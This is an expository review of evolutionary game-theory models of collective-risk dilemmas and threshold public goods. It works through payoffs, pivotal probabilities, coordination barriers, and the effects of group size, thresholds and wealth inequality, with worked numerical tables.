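# Institutional incentives in collective-risk dilemmas and threshold public goods

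## The collective-risk dilemma and how evolutionary models study it

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which every member of a group may lose what they have unless enough members contribute to preventing a disaster. Each member would rather let others contribute, but if too few do, everyone, including those who contributed, faces the same probability of loss. Researchers use the game mostly to model climate negotiations, but it also fits group hunting, voluntary public health measures and treaties that take effect only after a minimum number of ratifications. Much of the work concerns incentives: how large a reward or fine must be before contributing spreads through a population, who pays for it, and whether one institution for everyone works better than many small ones.

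### Public goods and thresholds

The game is one of a wider family of public goods problems. Definitions vary, but roughly, a public good is hard to withhold from anyone once it exists, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives street lighting, national defence and clean air as standard examples. Because people receive such a good whether or not they contribute, each has an incentive to free-ride, or benefit from others' contributions without making their own. If many people reason this way, the good may never be provided, leaving everyone worse off than if all had contributed.

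A threshold public good is provided either in full or not at all, whereas some other public goods grow a little with every contribution. In an eighteenth-century passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume described two neighbours who want to drain a meadow they share. Each can see that if he fails to do his part, the result is "the abandoning the whole project". Hume thought that if the meadow had a thousand owners, each would look for an excuse to shift the burden onto the rest.

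Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed a formal version in which each person makes a fixed contribution or none, and the good is provided only if enough people contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study the variant in which contributions are not refunded if the group falls short. In a group of N players with a threshold of M contributors, they call a player pivotal when exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 contribute, because the good is then provided only if that player contributes too. A pivotal player does better by contributing if the good is worth more to them than the contribution, while any other player does better by not contributing.

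So free-riding is no longer always the best reply, and the game has several equilibria (situations where no player gains by switching alone). If M is larger than one, it is an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. It is also an equilibrium for exactly M players to contribute, and Palfrey and Rosenthal identify M as the efficient number of contributors.

### The game itself

Later evolutionary models of the collective-risk dilemma have built on the version in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011). Each of the N group members starts with an endowment b. A cooperator contributes a fraction c of it, and a defector contributes nothing. If the group contains at least M cooperators, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses the remaining endowment with probability r, the risk. Santos and Pacheco also call r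 the perception of risk, but in the basic model it is the actual probability of loss, and players' beliefs are not modeled separately.

In a group with k cooperators, the expected payoffs are

$$\Pi_D(k) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } k \ge M \\ (1-r)\,b & \text{if } k < M \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \Pi_C(k) = \Pi_D(k) - cb.$$

With b = 1, c = 0.1 and r = 0.9, this gives:

| | Group reaches the threshold | Group misses the threshold |
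|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cooperator | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Within any group, a defector earns cb more than a cooperator. But a pivotal player, whose contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold, does better by contributing whenever r exceeds c, and here expects 0.9 from contributing and 0.1 from defecting. Santos and Pacheco's conclusion that rational players who meet only once will defect is therefore a little hasty, although players who decide simultaneously cannot know whether they are pivotal.

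Unlike the verbal rule, the formula subtracts the contribution even when the disaster strikes, so a cooperator who loses everything ends up with −cb instead of zero. Under the verbal rule, the bottom right entry of the table would be 0.09. The formula therefore somewhat exaggerates the cost of contributing in vain, but it makes the algebra very simple because the game becomes exactly a threshold public good without refunds. Contributing costs cb, and reaching the threshold is worth rb to every member, the average loss it prevents. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty and adaptive strategy* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) still uses these payoffs and adds agents who pay to learn the risk before deciding.

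### The experiment of 2008

The game began as a laboratory experiment. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common account, and after each one saw what the others had paid. The target was €120, half of the group's starting money, or €2 per person per round. If a group fell short, its members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the condition. Ten groups played under each condition.

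Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90%, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%.

A student who pays the fair share in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody in the group pays anything, each member can expect to keep €4 in the 90% condition, €20 in the 50% condition and €36 in the 10% condition. At 10%, a group does better by ignoring the target, so the ten failures there are unsurprising, but the five failures at 90% are puzzling. Those groups missed the target narrowly, which Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, call the worst possible outcome. A student who had paid €18 into an account that just fell short could expect to keep €2.20, little more than half of the €4 expected if nobody had paid. Later experiments added complications such as an uncertain target.

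### How a strategy spreads

Thirty groups of students show what people do when they first face the dilemma. Researchers use evolutionary models to study which behaviour lasts when people keep revising their choices based on how others fare. *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos, 2014) describes this evolution as social learning, not genetic change, in which decision-makers copy those of their peers' policies that appear to have done better. In these models, "fitness" means average payoff, and a "mutation" is a change of policy that does not come from copying.

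Take a very large population in which a share x cooperates, and let groups of N form at random. The number of cooperators among a player's N − 1 partners then follows a binomial distribution, and averaging over it gives the payoff that each strategy earns:

$$f_D(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{N-1}{k} x^k (1-x)^{N-1-k}\, \Pi_D(k), \qquad f_C(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{N-1}{k} x^k (1-x)^{N-1-k}\, \Pi_C(k+1).$$

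The k + 1 appears because a cooperator counts towards their own group's threshold. Suppose N = 6 and M = 3, with the other values as in the table. When half the population cooperates, a defector's group reaches the threshold with probability 0.50 and a cooperator's group with probability 0.81. The average payoffs are 0.55 for defectors and 0.73 for cooperators, so cooperators earn more on average even though they earn less than the defectors in every mixed group they join. When only 10% cooperate, one more contributor seldom brings a group up to the threshold, and defectors average 0.11 while cooperators average 0.07.

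Vasconcelos (2016), in *Emergence and Self-organization of Cooperation*, explains how imitation turns these averages into a law of motion. Everyone is equally likely to reconsider, so the chance that a defector does so is proportional to 1 − x. The chance that this defector then looks at a cooperator is proportional to x. Copying runs towards the strategy with the higher payoff, at a rate that grows with the difference. Multiplying the three together yields the replicator equation:

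$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\bigl[f_C(x) - f_D(x)\bigr].$$

Cooperation grows when cooperators earn more on average than defectors and shrinks when they earn less. It stays constant where the two payoffs are equal, and also at x = 0 and x = 1, where everyone behaves alike and there is no other behavior to copy. Such a resting point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. In the example, cooperation falls when it starts at 10% and rises when it starts at 50%, so a coordination barrier lies between the two. If the risk is high enough, there is also a stable point at a higher level of cooperation, where cooperators and defectors coexist.

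The replicator equation leaves no room for chance, which is hard to defend for a summit of a hundred or so states. For a finite population of size Z, modellers compute the same averages by drawing partners without replacement, and then use a probabilistic imitation rule. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed the one that became standard, which they call pairwise comparison. A randomly chosen player i looks at another randomly chosen player j and adopts j's strategy with probability

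$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_j - f_i)}}.$$

The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, players copy with probability 0.5 whatever the payoffs, and the population drifts at random. As β grows, the probability of copying someone who earns more approaches 1. At intermediate values, players sometimes copy someone who earns less. For the payoff gap of 0.18 in the example and β = 5, the value in Santos and Pacheco's main calculations, a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.71, and a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.29. At β = 1, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. Doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues showed that, for weak selection and a very large population, the rule reduces to the replicator equation apart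 from a change of speed.

With copying alone, a finite population eventually becomes uniform and stays that way. Models therefore add random exploration. With a small probability μ, the player who is revising picks a strategy at random instead of copying someone. Santos and Pacheco set μ to 0.01. Real people may explore more often than that. At a meeting of the German Physical Society (DPG), researchers described an experiment with a simple game on a lattice in which participants changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. Because the game was different, the experiment does not provide a value of μ for the collective-risk dilemma, but it is a reason to check whether a result holds when μ is larger.

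### Stationary distribution and group achievement

At any moment the number i of cooperators, somewhere between 0 and Z, describes the finite population completely. Each revision moves it up by one, down by one, or not at all, with probabilities $T^+(i)$ and $T^-(i)$ that depend only on the current number. Exploration makes every number reachable from every other. In the long run the population therefore spends a definite share of its time at each i, wherever it started, and these shares $\bar{p}_i$ form the stationary distribution. With two strategies they are easy to compute. Over a long period, steps from i to i + 1 must be as frequent as steps back, so

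$$\bar{p}_i\, T^+(i) = \bar{p}_{i+1}\, T^-(i+1).$$

One gives $\bar{p}_0$ any positive value, works upwards, and rescales so that the shares add up to one.

Group achievement combines this distribution with the threshold. If $a_G(i)$ is the fraction of randomly formed groups with at least M cooperators when the population contains i of them, group achievement is

$$\eta_G = \sum_{i=0}^{Z} \bar{p}_i\, a_G(i).$$

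Group achievement can differ considerably from the average level of cooperation. For example, two populations of 50 can both average 50% cooperators. If one always has 25 cooperators, about 67% of its groups succeed when N = 6 and M = 3. If the other spends half its time with no cooperators and half with only cooperators, its group achievement is 50%.

$\eta_G$ measures how often groups reach the threshold, which understates how often they avoid disaster, because a group that falls short still escapes with probability 1 − r. It also doesn't show how long a population takes to start reaching the threshold. Chance can move a population past a coordination barrier that it could never cross under the replicator equation, but this may take a very long time. Traulsen and colleagues found that, in two-player games with a stable mixture, the time a population needs to settle on one strategy can grow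 without limit as selection gets stronger. A population with a high $\eta_G$ may therefore fail for a long time at first, which matters if the disaster would strike at a fixed time.

### What the basic model leaves out

Players make an all-or-nothing choice and cannot base it on what they know about the others. Santos and Pacheco acknowledge this and note that countries in a climate negotiation would be better informed and could vary how much they give.

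They also play only once. Abou Chakra and Traulsen objected that earlier evolutionary models had in effect reduced the ten-round game to a single round, and they simulated it with multiple rounds. In their version, a strategy specifies, for each round, a level of the common account and how much to pay when the account is above or below it. At high risk, more than 80% of games met the target. However, steady contributors lost out to players who paid nothing in the first half and their entire fair share in the second. Contributions moved to the first half once the account earned enough interest to make early contributions more valuable. A one-shot model can represent whether a group reaches the target, but it leaves out this delay, and several groups in the 2008 experiment ended just short of the target.

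The basic model also assumes that groups form at random. As Vasconcelos explains, averaging over all possible groups disregards a player's history and position in a network, so the model has no reputations, alliances or neighbours. Some structured populations behave like a randomly mixed one with adjusted parameters, which makes the assumption less drastic than it looks, though not harmless.

The simplification that matters most for policy is that each group faces its own disaster. Payoffs depend only on the number of cooperators in one's own group, so a group that reaches its threshold is safe even if every other group fails. This assumption fits a village maintaining its own flood defences, but it fits climate change poorly because a region that meets its emissions target still suffers from everyone else's emissions. Pacheco and colleagues nevertheless draw on the model to recommend many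 small climate agreements over a single global one. If a single disaster strikes everybody, the group is the whole population (N = Z), and dividing people into smaller groups does not change that.

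## How the risk of disaster can sustain cooperation

In the basic model, a defector always earns more than the cooperators in the same group. Santos and Pacheco showed that cooperation can still last if the risk of disaster is high enough relative to the cost of contributing, because a contribution sometimes decides whether the group reaches its threshold. How often this happens depends on how many other people contribute, and this dependence explains most of the model's behaviour.

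Here r is again the actual risk, which players in the model don't estimate. Members of failed groups tend to end up poorer, and other players are less likely to copy those who earn little. Risk therefore affects cooperation through past losses rather than fear of future ones.

### When contributing pays

Compare a cooperator and a defector who each join N − 1 partners, of whom k contribute. The cooperator's group has k + 1 contributors and the defector's has k. If k is at least M, both groups succeed, and if k is M − 2 or less, both fall short. Either way, the cooperator ends up cb worse off. Only when k is exactly M − 1 does the cooperator's group succeed where the defector's fails, which is worth rb:

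$$\Pi_C(k+1) - \Pi_D(k) = \begin{cases} rb - cb & \text{if } k = M-1 \\ -cb & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To average this over all the groups a player might join, one needs only the probability that exactly M − 1 partners contribute. This is the pivotal probability. If a share x of a very large population cooperates, it is

$$\Gamma(x) = \binom{N-1}{M-1}\,(1-x)^{N-M}\,x^{M-1}.$$

Cooperators' average advantage over defectors is then

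$$f_C(x) - f_D(x) = b\,\bigl[\,r\,\Gamma(x) - c\,\bigr].$$

Cooperation spreads when Γ(x) is greater than c/r and declines when it is smaller. The endowment b affects the speed of change but not its direction. The formula is linear in r, so for players who cannot adjust to the risk, only its average matters. Zhou and colleagues draw r uniformly at random between 0 and 1, which gives players who always contribute or never do the same average payoffs as a fixed risk of 0.5.

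### The barrier and the coexistence point

Suppose that 1 < M < N. One more contribution is very unlikely to be decisive when almost nobody contributes, and it is unnecessary when almost everybody does. Γ is therefore zero at x = 0 and x = 1. Between these values, its derivative has the same sign as (M − 1) − (N − 1)x, so Γ rises until x = (M − 1)/(N − 1) and then falls.

If c/r is above the peak of Γ, cooperators earn less on average at every x, and cooperation dies out from any starting point. If c/r is below the peak, Γ crosses it twice. To the left of the lower crossing, cooperators do worse and become rarer. Between the crossings they do better and spread, and to the right of the upper crossing they do worse again. The lower crossing is therefore the coordination barrier and the upper one is the coexistence point. In the borderline case, where c/r equals the peak, the two merge. (Santos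 and Pacheco's main text attaches these cases to the wrong values of c/r, but the proof in their Methods has them right.)

For groups of six with a threshold of three, Γ(x) = 10x²(1 − x)³, which peaks at 0.346 when x = 0.4. If contributing costs a tenth of the endowment, the risk must exceed 0.1/0.346, or about 0.29, for cooperation to last. The table below gives results for several levels of risk, with b = 1. Its last two columns describe the coexistence point or, where there is none, a population of defectors.

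| Risk r | c/r | Coordination barrier | Coexistence point | Groups that reach the threshold | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | none | none | 0% | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 58% | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 95% | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 95% | 0.88 |

A higher risk lowers the barrier and raises the level of cooperation that a population reaches after crossing it. The coexistence point appears abruptly, at 40% cooperators, when the risk r passes 0.29, but a population without cooperators remains without them. If the risk falls slowly from a high level, cooperation shrinks to about 40% and then collapses. Raising the risk back to 0.30 would not restore it, because the population would then be below the barrier.

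The last column of the table shows that people at the coexistence point have a slightly higher expected payoff when disaster is certain to follow failure than when its probability is 0.5, because more of them contribute. They also do much better than people facing a risk of 0.28, who all defect and can expect 0.72. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, found a similar pattern in a two-player version in which each player could give nothing, half of their endowment or all of it. They simulated 20,000 random starting populations for each level of risk, and average payoffs were lowest at intermediate risk. But populations that start below the barrier only lose more as the risk rises, so this isn't an argument for making disasters more likely.

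### How far the barrier depends on the details

The table shows a barrier of 0.12 even when disaster is certain. Near x = 0, a lone cooperator is almost never pivotal, so raising the risk r adds very little to the expected benefit of cooperating. The cooperator's disadvantage therefore stays close to cb at any level of risk.

The same obstacle appears in a richer model from *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Besides ordinary cooperators and defectors, the population contains protective cooperators, who pay an extra cost to operate something like an epidemic surveillance network. The network reduces the risk for everyone in the group, but only if enough members help to run it. Protective cooperators do better than ordinary ones when the expected loss they prevent by completing the quorum exceeds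 the extra cost. If the quorum is at least two, making the protection more effective does not help the first few protectors who appear among defectors. But it can create a stable mixture of protectors and defectors for populations that already have enough protectors.

Part of the barrier in Santos and Pacheco's model arises because their formula charges cooperators for the contribution even when disaster takes everything else. Fontanari (2024), in *Cooperation in the face of crisis*, instead lets everyone hit by the disaster finish with nothing. Contributing in vain then costs less, because a person who would have lost the money anyway is no worse off for having given it away. The advantage of cooperating, again with b = 1, becomes

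$$r\,\Gamma(x) - c\,\bigl[1 - r\,P(x)\bigr],$$

where P(x) is the probability that at most M − 2 partners contribute, which means that the group fails even with one's own contribution. In the running example, the critical risk falls from 0.29 to 0.26. The barrier moves from 0.20 to 0.13 at r = 0.5 and from 0.13 to 0.04 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 it disappears, so any small group of cooperators can grow. Fontanari's rule is closer to the verbal description of the game, and to the experiment of 2008, than Santos and Pacheco's formula. Their barrier is therefore a reasonable approximation at moderate risk and a considerable overstatement when disaster is nearly certain. The coexistence point hardly changes at r = 0.5, where it moves from 0.63 to 0.64.

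The sharp threshold matters too. If each contribution reduced the probability of disaster by the same amount, from r with no contributors to zero with six, one more contribution would always be worth r/6. Cooperation would take over from any starting level above zero if r were greater than 0.6, and disappear if it were smaller, with no barrier or stable mixture. Both arise because contributions matter most near the middle, which does not require a perfectly sharp threshold. In *The Increased Risk of Joint Venture Promotes Social Cooperation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2013) studied a related game in which contributions are multiplied and shared out only if the joint venture succeeds. When the chance of success followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, they found a barrier and a stable mixture for suitable returns on contributions. With a linear curve,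 there was only a barrier, and a population that crossed it came to consist entirely of cooperators. Their game has a barrier even in the linear case because each contribution raises both the chance of success and the amount to be shared.

### Crossing the barrier by chance

In a finite population, chance and exploration can move the population past the barrier to cooperation. Santos and Pacheco calculated stationary distributions for a population of 50, again with N = 6, M = 3 and c = 0.1, and found that at high risk the population spends most of its time with cooperators in the majority, regardless of where it started. They concluded that chance makes the barrier irrelevant. Pacheco and colleagues report the same result with half as much exploration.

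A population of 50 defectors at r = 1 illustrates why crossing is possible. About one revision in a hundred turns a player into a cooperator through exploration rather than imitation. The new cooperator earns less than the defectors, but by at most 0.1. With selection strength β = 5, a defector who looks at a cooperator still switches with probability 0.38, while a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.62. The number of cooperators therefore tends to fall, but it makes frequent short runs upwards. It needs to reach only eight, since drawing partners without replacement puts the barrier between seven and eight cooperators in this population. Cooperators then earn more than defectors. Their advantage grows to as much as 0.23, at which point a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.76. Falling back from the coexistence point would take a very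 long run of unlikely switches.

At r = 0.5 the contest is closer. The barrier is at about 11 cooperators, and above it their advantage never exceeds 0.064. The pull towards coexistence is thus weaker than the pull back towards defection near zero, although it acts over a wider range. Solving the equations for the stationary distribution with Santos and Pacheco's settings shows how much this matters:

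| Risk r | Time spent below the barrier | Group achievement | Average revisions per player to get from no cooperators to the coexistence point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no barrier | 2% | no coexistence point |
| 0.50 | 10% | 72% | about 170 |
| 1.00 | almost none | 94% | about 60 |

These figures support Santos and Pacheco's claim about long-run behaviour, but "irrelevant" is too strong a word given the last column. If each state reconsidered its climate policy once a year, a world of 50 defecting states would take about 170 years on average to reach the coexistence point at r = 0.5, and about 60 years at r = 1. In the meantime, most of its groups would miss the threshold, and at r = 1 every group that missed it would suffer the disaster. Fontanari points out that such models let people face the catastrophe repeatedly, whereas real disasters of this kind usually leave no second chance.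 High group achievement is therefore encouraging mainly for recurrent problems such as seasonal floods.

The result also depends on how often players explore, because exploration constantly adds cooperators to a population that has few of them. Even in a very large population, where chance averages out, exploration at the same rate keeps about 4% of players cooperating at r = 0.5 and lowers the barrier from 20% to about 17%. At r = 1, it keeps about 5% cooperating and lowers the barrier from 12% to about 9%. The population has to cross only the remaining gap by chance. This is much harder in a larger population, where the same percentage gap means many more people must switch against the odds.

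Chance can end cooperation as well. Fontanari simulated populations without exploration, in groups of ten with a threshold of six and a cost of 0.1, starting from 80% cooperators. Above the critical risk, about 0.33 for these settings, cooperators and defectors coexisted until chance eliminated the cooperators. The typical time until this happened grew exponentially with population size. At r = 0.5, Fontanari's fitted growth rate implies that cooperation lasts about forty times as long among 150 people as among 50. Coexistence is therefore stable for most practical purposes in large populations at high risk, but small populations need some exploration to keep cooperation going.

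### Whether rational players would defect

A person deciding whether to contribute has to compare their group with and without their own contribution, and a pivotal player gains by contributing whenever r exceeds c. Santos and Pacheco remark that rational players who meet only once will defect, but they base this on a comparison between members of the same group.

Suppose exactly three of six players contribute, with the usual threshold of three. A contributor who withdrew would save 0.1 but bring the group below the threshold, at an expected loss of r. A defector who joined in would pay 0.1 and gain nothing. If r is greater than 0.1, nobody gains by changing their choice alone, so this is an equilibrium. There are 20 such equilibria, one for each possible set of three contributors, in addition to the one in which nobody contributes. Hilbe and colleagues extend the argument to players who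 can choose how much to give. Any outcome in which the group exactly meets its target is an equilibrium, provided nobody pays more than they would expect to lose if the group failed, so contributions can be very unequal.

Rational players may still end up defecting, because they might expect others to defect or be unable to settle who should contribute. If they cannot assign roles, a natural equilibrium to consider is one in which everyone contributes with the same probability p. Players are willing to randomise only if contributing and defecting give the same expected payoff, which requires Γ(p) = c/r. The same condition determines the barrier and the coexistence point. Nöldeke and Peña analyse these equilibria in the threshold game and note that the one with the higher probability gives everyone the higher payoff and is also the stable one under the replicator equation. At r = 0.5, each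 player in that equilibrium contributes with probability 0.63. Rational players who cannot coordinate could therefore contribute as often, on average, as the imitators in Santos and Pacheco's model.

When everyone contributes at random in this way, 14% of groups miss the threshold and others have more contributors than they need. This lack of coordination reduces the average payoff to 0.87, compared with 0.95 if exactly three players contributed.

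Coordination also lowers the risk needed to sustain cooperation. For a group of six with these costs, three contributions benefit the group once r exceeds 0.05, because they cost 0.3 in total and prevent an expected loss of 6r. Once r exceeds 0.1, each of the three is willing to pay if the other two do. But if players contribute independently of one another, as in the evolutionary model, cooperation cannot last unless r exceeds 0.29. At a risk of 0.2, a group that can agree on who will contribute can stably avoid the disaster, while a population of randomly matched imitators returns to defection.

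## Group size, the share who must contribute, and unequal members

The critical risk of 0.29 applies to groups of six that need three contributors. Larger groups need a higher risk, but how much higher depends on how the threshold M changes with group size N. A village that needs two people to work a floodgate still needs two after more families move in, so M stays fixed. If a region has to halve its emissions and every member emits about the same, M grows with the group and the share M/N stays fixed. Santos and Pacheco expect most real problems to fall between these two cases.

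They calculated both for groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 48 in a population of 50, with c/r = 0.1. In one set of calculations M was always 2, and in the other it was half the group. Cooperators were rarer in larger groups in both sets. Larger groups had a lower coordination barrier when M was fixed at 2, but a higher one when M was half the group.

The table below shows the two cases for c = 0.1, and r is the actual risk. The last three columns assume a very large population in which disaster is certain to follow failure (r = 1).

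| N | M | Least risk, very large population | Least risk, population of 50 | Barrier | Coexistence point | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 97% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 91% |
| 24 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.37 | below 0.01 | 0.15 | 89% |
| 48 | 2 | 0.27 | none is enough | below 0.01 | 0.07 | 88% |
| 12 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 91% |
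| 24 | 12 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 85% |
| 48 | 24 | 0.86 | none is enough | 0.45 | 0.53 | 71% |

### Why size matters more when the share is fixed

Cooperation can last only if the pivotal probability Γ exceeds c/r at some share of cooperators, so the risk r must exceed c divided by the peak of Γ. When half the group must contribute (M = N/2), the peak is 0.44 for groups of 4, 0.24 for groups of 12 and 0.12 for groups of 48. With c = 0.1, the risk must therefore exceed 0.23, 0.42 and 0.86, respectively.

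Γ is the chance that the number of contributing partners takes one particular value, M − 1, and it peaks when that value is also the average. The actual number varies around the average with a standard deviation of √((N − 1)x(1 − x)). As the group grows, the probability spreads over a range whose width grows with the square root of N, and each single value gets a correspondingly smaller part of it. The normal approximation gives

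$$\Gamma_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi (N-1)\,x(1-x)}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{N-1}} \quad \text{for } x \approx \tfrac12.$$

Making the group four times as large thus roughly doubles the minimum risk of disaster needed to sustain cooperation. Groups of more than 64 members cannot sustain cooperation at this cost, even if disaster is certain when they miss the threshold. A group of 200 that needs 100 contributors could sustain cooperation only if contributing cost less than about 5.6% of the endowment.

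When M is fixed, the peak moves to smaller x as the group grows, so the average number of contributing partners there stays at M − 1 and its spread hardly changes. For M = 2, the peak's height falls from 0.44 in groups of four to a limit of 0.37. Nöldeke and Peña prove that the limit is positive for every fixed threshold above one. They contrast this with thresholds proportional to group size. Palfrey and Rosenthal had already argued that, with such proportional thresholds, equilibria with randomised contributions disappear in large groups.

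Nöldeke and Peña also prove that, with M fixed, both the probability of success and the average payoff fall as the group grows. In the table's example, increasing the group size from 4 to 48 cuts the share of cooperators from 80% to 7%, but the success rate drops only from 97% to 88% and the average payoff from 0.89 to 0.87. The larger group still needs only two contributions, so it can usually succeed with a low share of cooperators.

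A multi-round experiment and a multi-round model also suggest that larger groups do worse. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size in collective-risk climate dilemmas* (2016) reports an experiment with fines for free-riders, in which larger groups contributed less and missed the target more often unless a fine was certain. In the simulations in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, cooperation was typically lower in large groups, although the timing of contributions could offset this.

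### When the group is most of the population

For groups of 48, the table gives very different answers for a population of 50 and a very large one. Imitators compare their payoffs with those of other people, and in a small population those people are often in the same group. A cooperator and a defector who share a group also share its fate, so the defector is simply cb ahead. The threshold can favour the cooperator only in groups that contain one of the two and not the other. Averaging over all groups gives

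$$f_C - f_D = b\left[\,r\,\frac{Z-N}{Z-1}\,\Gamma_Z - c\,\right],$$

where Γ_Z is the chance that exactly M − 1 of N − 1 partners contribute when they come from the Z − 2 people other than the two being compared.

For N = 6 and Z = 50, the new factor is 0.90, which makes little difference. For N = 48, it is 0.04, and contributing is never advantageous, whatever the risk and whether M is 2 or 24. So part of what Santos and Pacheco present as an effect of group size is an effect of N approaching Z. When N equals Z, the factor is zero, so cooperators always earn less than defectors, however high the risk and however easy the target.

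### Stricter thresholds

Santos and Pacheco found that raising M in a group of fixed size raises both the barrier and the level of cooperation beyond it. For groups of six in a very large population, with c = 0.1 and an actual risk of 0.5, the figures are:

| Threshold M | Barrier | Coexistence point | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 91% |
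| 5 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 97% |
| 6 | 0.72 | everyone cooperates | 100% |

A stricter threshold lets fewer members free-ride. If five of six must contribute, a defector is likely to make the group miss the threshold, so few people defect once most cooperate. But more than half of the population must contribute first.

Replacing M by N + 1 − M, and x by 1 − x, leaves Γ unchanged. A group of 48 that requires 47 contributors therefore needs the same minimum risk, 0.27, as a group of 48 that requires only two. At r = 1, the group that requires 47 has a barrier of 0.93, and more than 99% of people cooperate at its coexistence point. Near-unanimous cooperation can therefore be stable in a large group, but it is very hard to start. Increasing group size does the most harm when about half the members must contribute.

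### Groups of different sizes

Real agreements overlap and vary in size. Santos and Pacheco modeled this with a scale-free network, in which a few people (hubs) have many contacts and most have few. Each person forms a group with all of their contacts and also plays in the groups those contacts form. The population had 500 people, and groups averaged seven members.

When every group needed three contributors (M = 3) and the risk was high, the coexistence point was considerably higher than in a well-mixed population, and the barrier was slightly lower. The effect was weaker when M was three-sevenths of each group. Santos and Pacheco explain that large groups easily find three contributors, so their hubs do well. If the hubs cooperate, members of smaller groups copy them, which helps those groups meet thresholds that are stricter relative to their size. Pacheco and colleagues add that the benefit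 vanishes when the risk is low.

Two features of the calculation limit how general the result is. First, a person's payoff is the sum over all the games they play, so hubs look successful partly because they collect more endowments, and defecting hubs would be influential for the same reason. Second, Santos and Pacheco placed cooperators at random on the network and averaged over many arrangements, so the result leaves out any clusters that imitation would create.

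Larger groups are also at a disadvantage on networks. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) analyses a public goods game without a threshold on networks where everyone belongs to the same number of groups. Cooperation was easier to sustain than in a well-mixed population, but groups of three still needed a higher return on contributions than pairs did.

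### Rich and poor members

Vasconcelos, Santos, Pacheco and Levin (2014), in *Climate policies under wealth inequality*, divided a population of 200 into 40 rich and 160 poor players. The rich start with 2.5 and the poor with 0.625, so each class holds half the wealth. Cooperators of either class give a tenth of their endowment. Groups have six members and need a total of 0.3, which is three times the average contribution. One rich and one poor contributor are enough, but the approximately 26% of groups without rich members need five of their six members to contribute.

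The model also includes homophily, the tendency to copy people of one's own class. At h = 0 class makes no difference to whom a player might copy, and at h = 1 the rich copy only the rich and the poor only the poor. Group achievement depended heavily on it:

| Risk r | h = 0 | h = 0.7 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 80% | 21% |

Without homophily, group achievement was higher in unequal populations than in equal ones at every level of risk. The rich contributed more often than the poor, 57% against 46% at an actual risk of r = 0.2. With complete homophily, group achievement was generally lower than in equal populations. At r = 0.3, the rich kept contributing but the poor largely stopped. The rich cannot make up for this, because if they all contributed and no poor player did, only 34% of groups would reach the target.

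Mixing helps partly because players in the model compare raw payoffs, without adjusting for whether someone is rich or poor. At r = 0.2, a rich cooperator whose groups always fail still expects 1.75, while no poor player can earn more than 0.625. With the selection strength used here (β = 3), a poor player who compares themselves with a rich one copies them with a probability of at least 0.96, whatever the rich player does. In effect the poor follow the rich, which helps as long as the rich cooperate. Vasconcelos and colleagues state that the rich imitate the poor more often than the reverse, which is hard to reconcile with these payoffs.

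A few poor players who contribute unconditionally can greatly increase group achievement. With complete homophily, r = 0.2 and somewhat stronger selection, making 10% of the poor permanent cooperators raised group achievement from 0.4% to 58%. Making 10% of the rich permanent cooperators, who give the same total amount, raised it only to 22%.

The collapse under homophily also depends on the assumption that risk is fixed. Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, let the risk fall as more groups succeed. Complete homophily then lowered group achievement by 25%, and about a quarter of the poor kept contributing.

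Members can differ in risk as well as wealth. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022), agents facing unequal risks learned by trial and error. When the average risk was 0.5, greater inequality made groups less successful, because agents at low risk cut their contributions by more than agents at high risk raised theirs. It is unclear whether people behave like the rich and poor players in these models. In an experiment reported in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, poorer participants contributed more than richer ones, sometimes twice as much.

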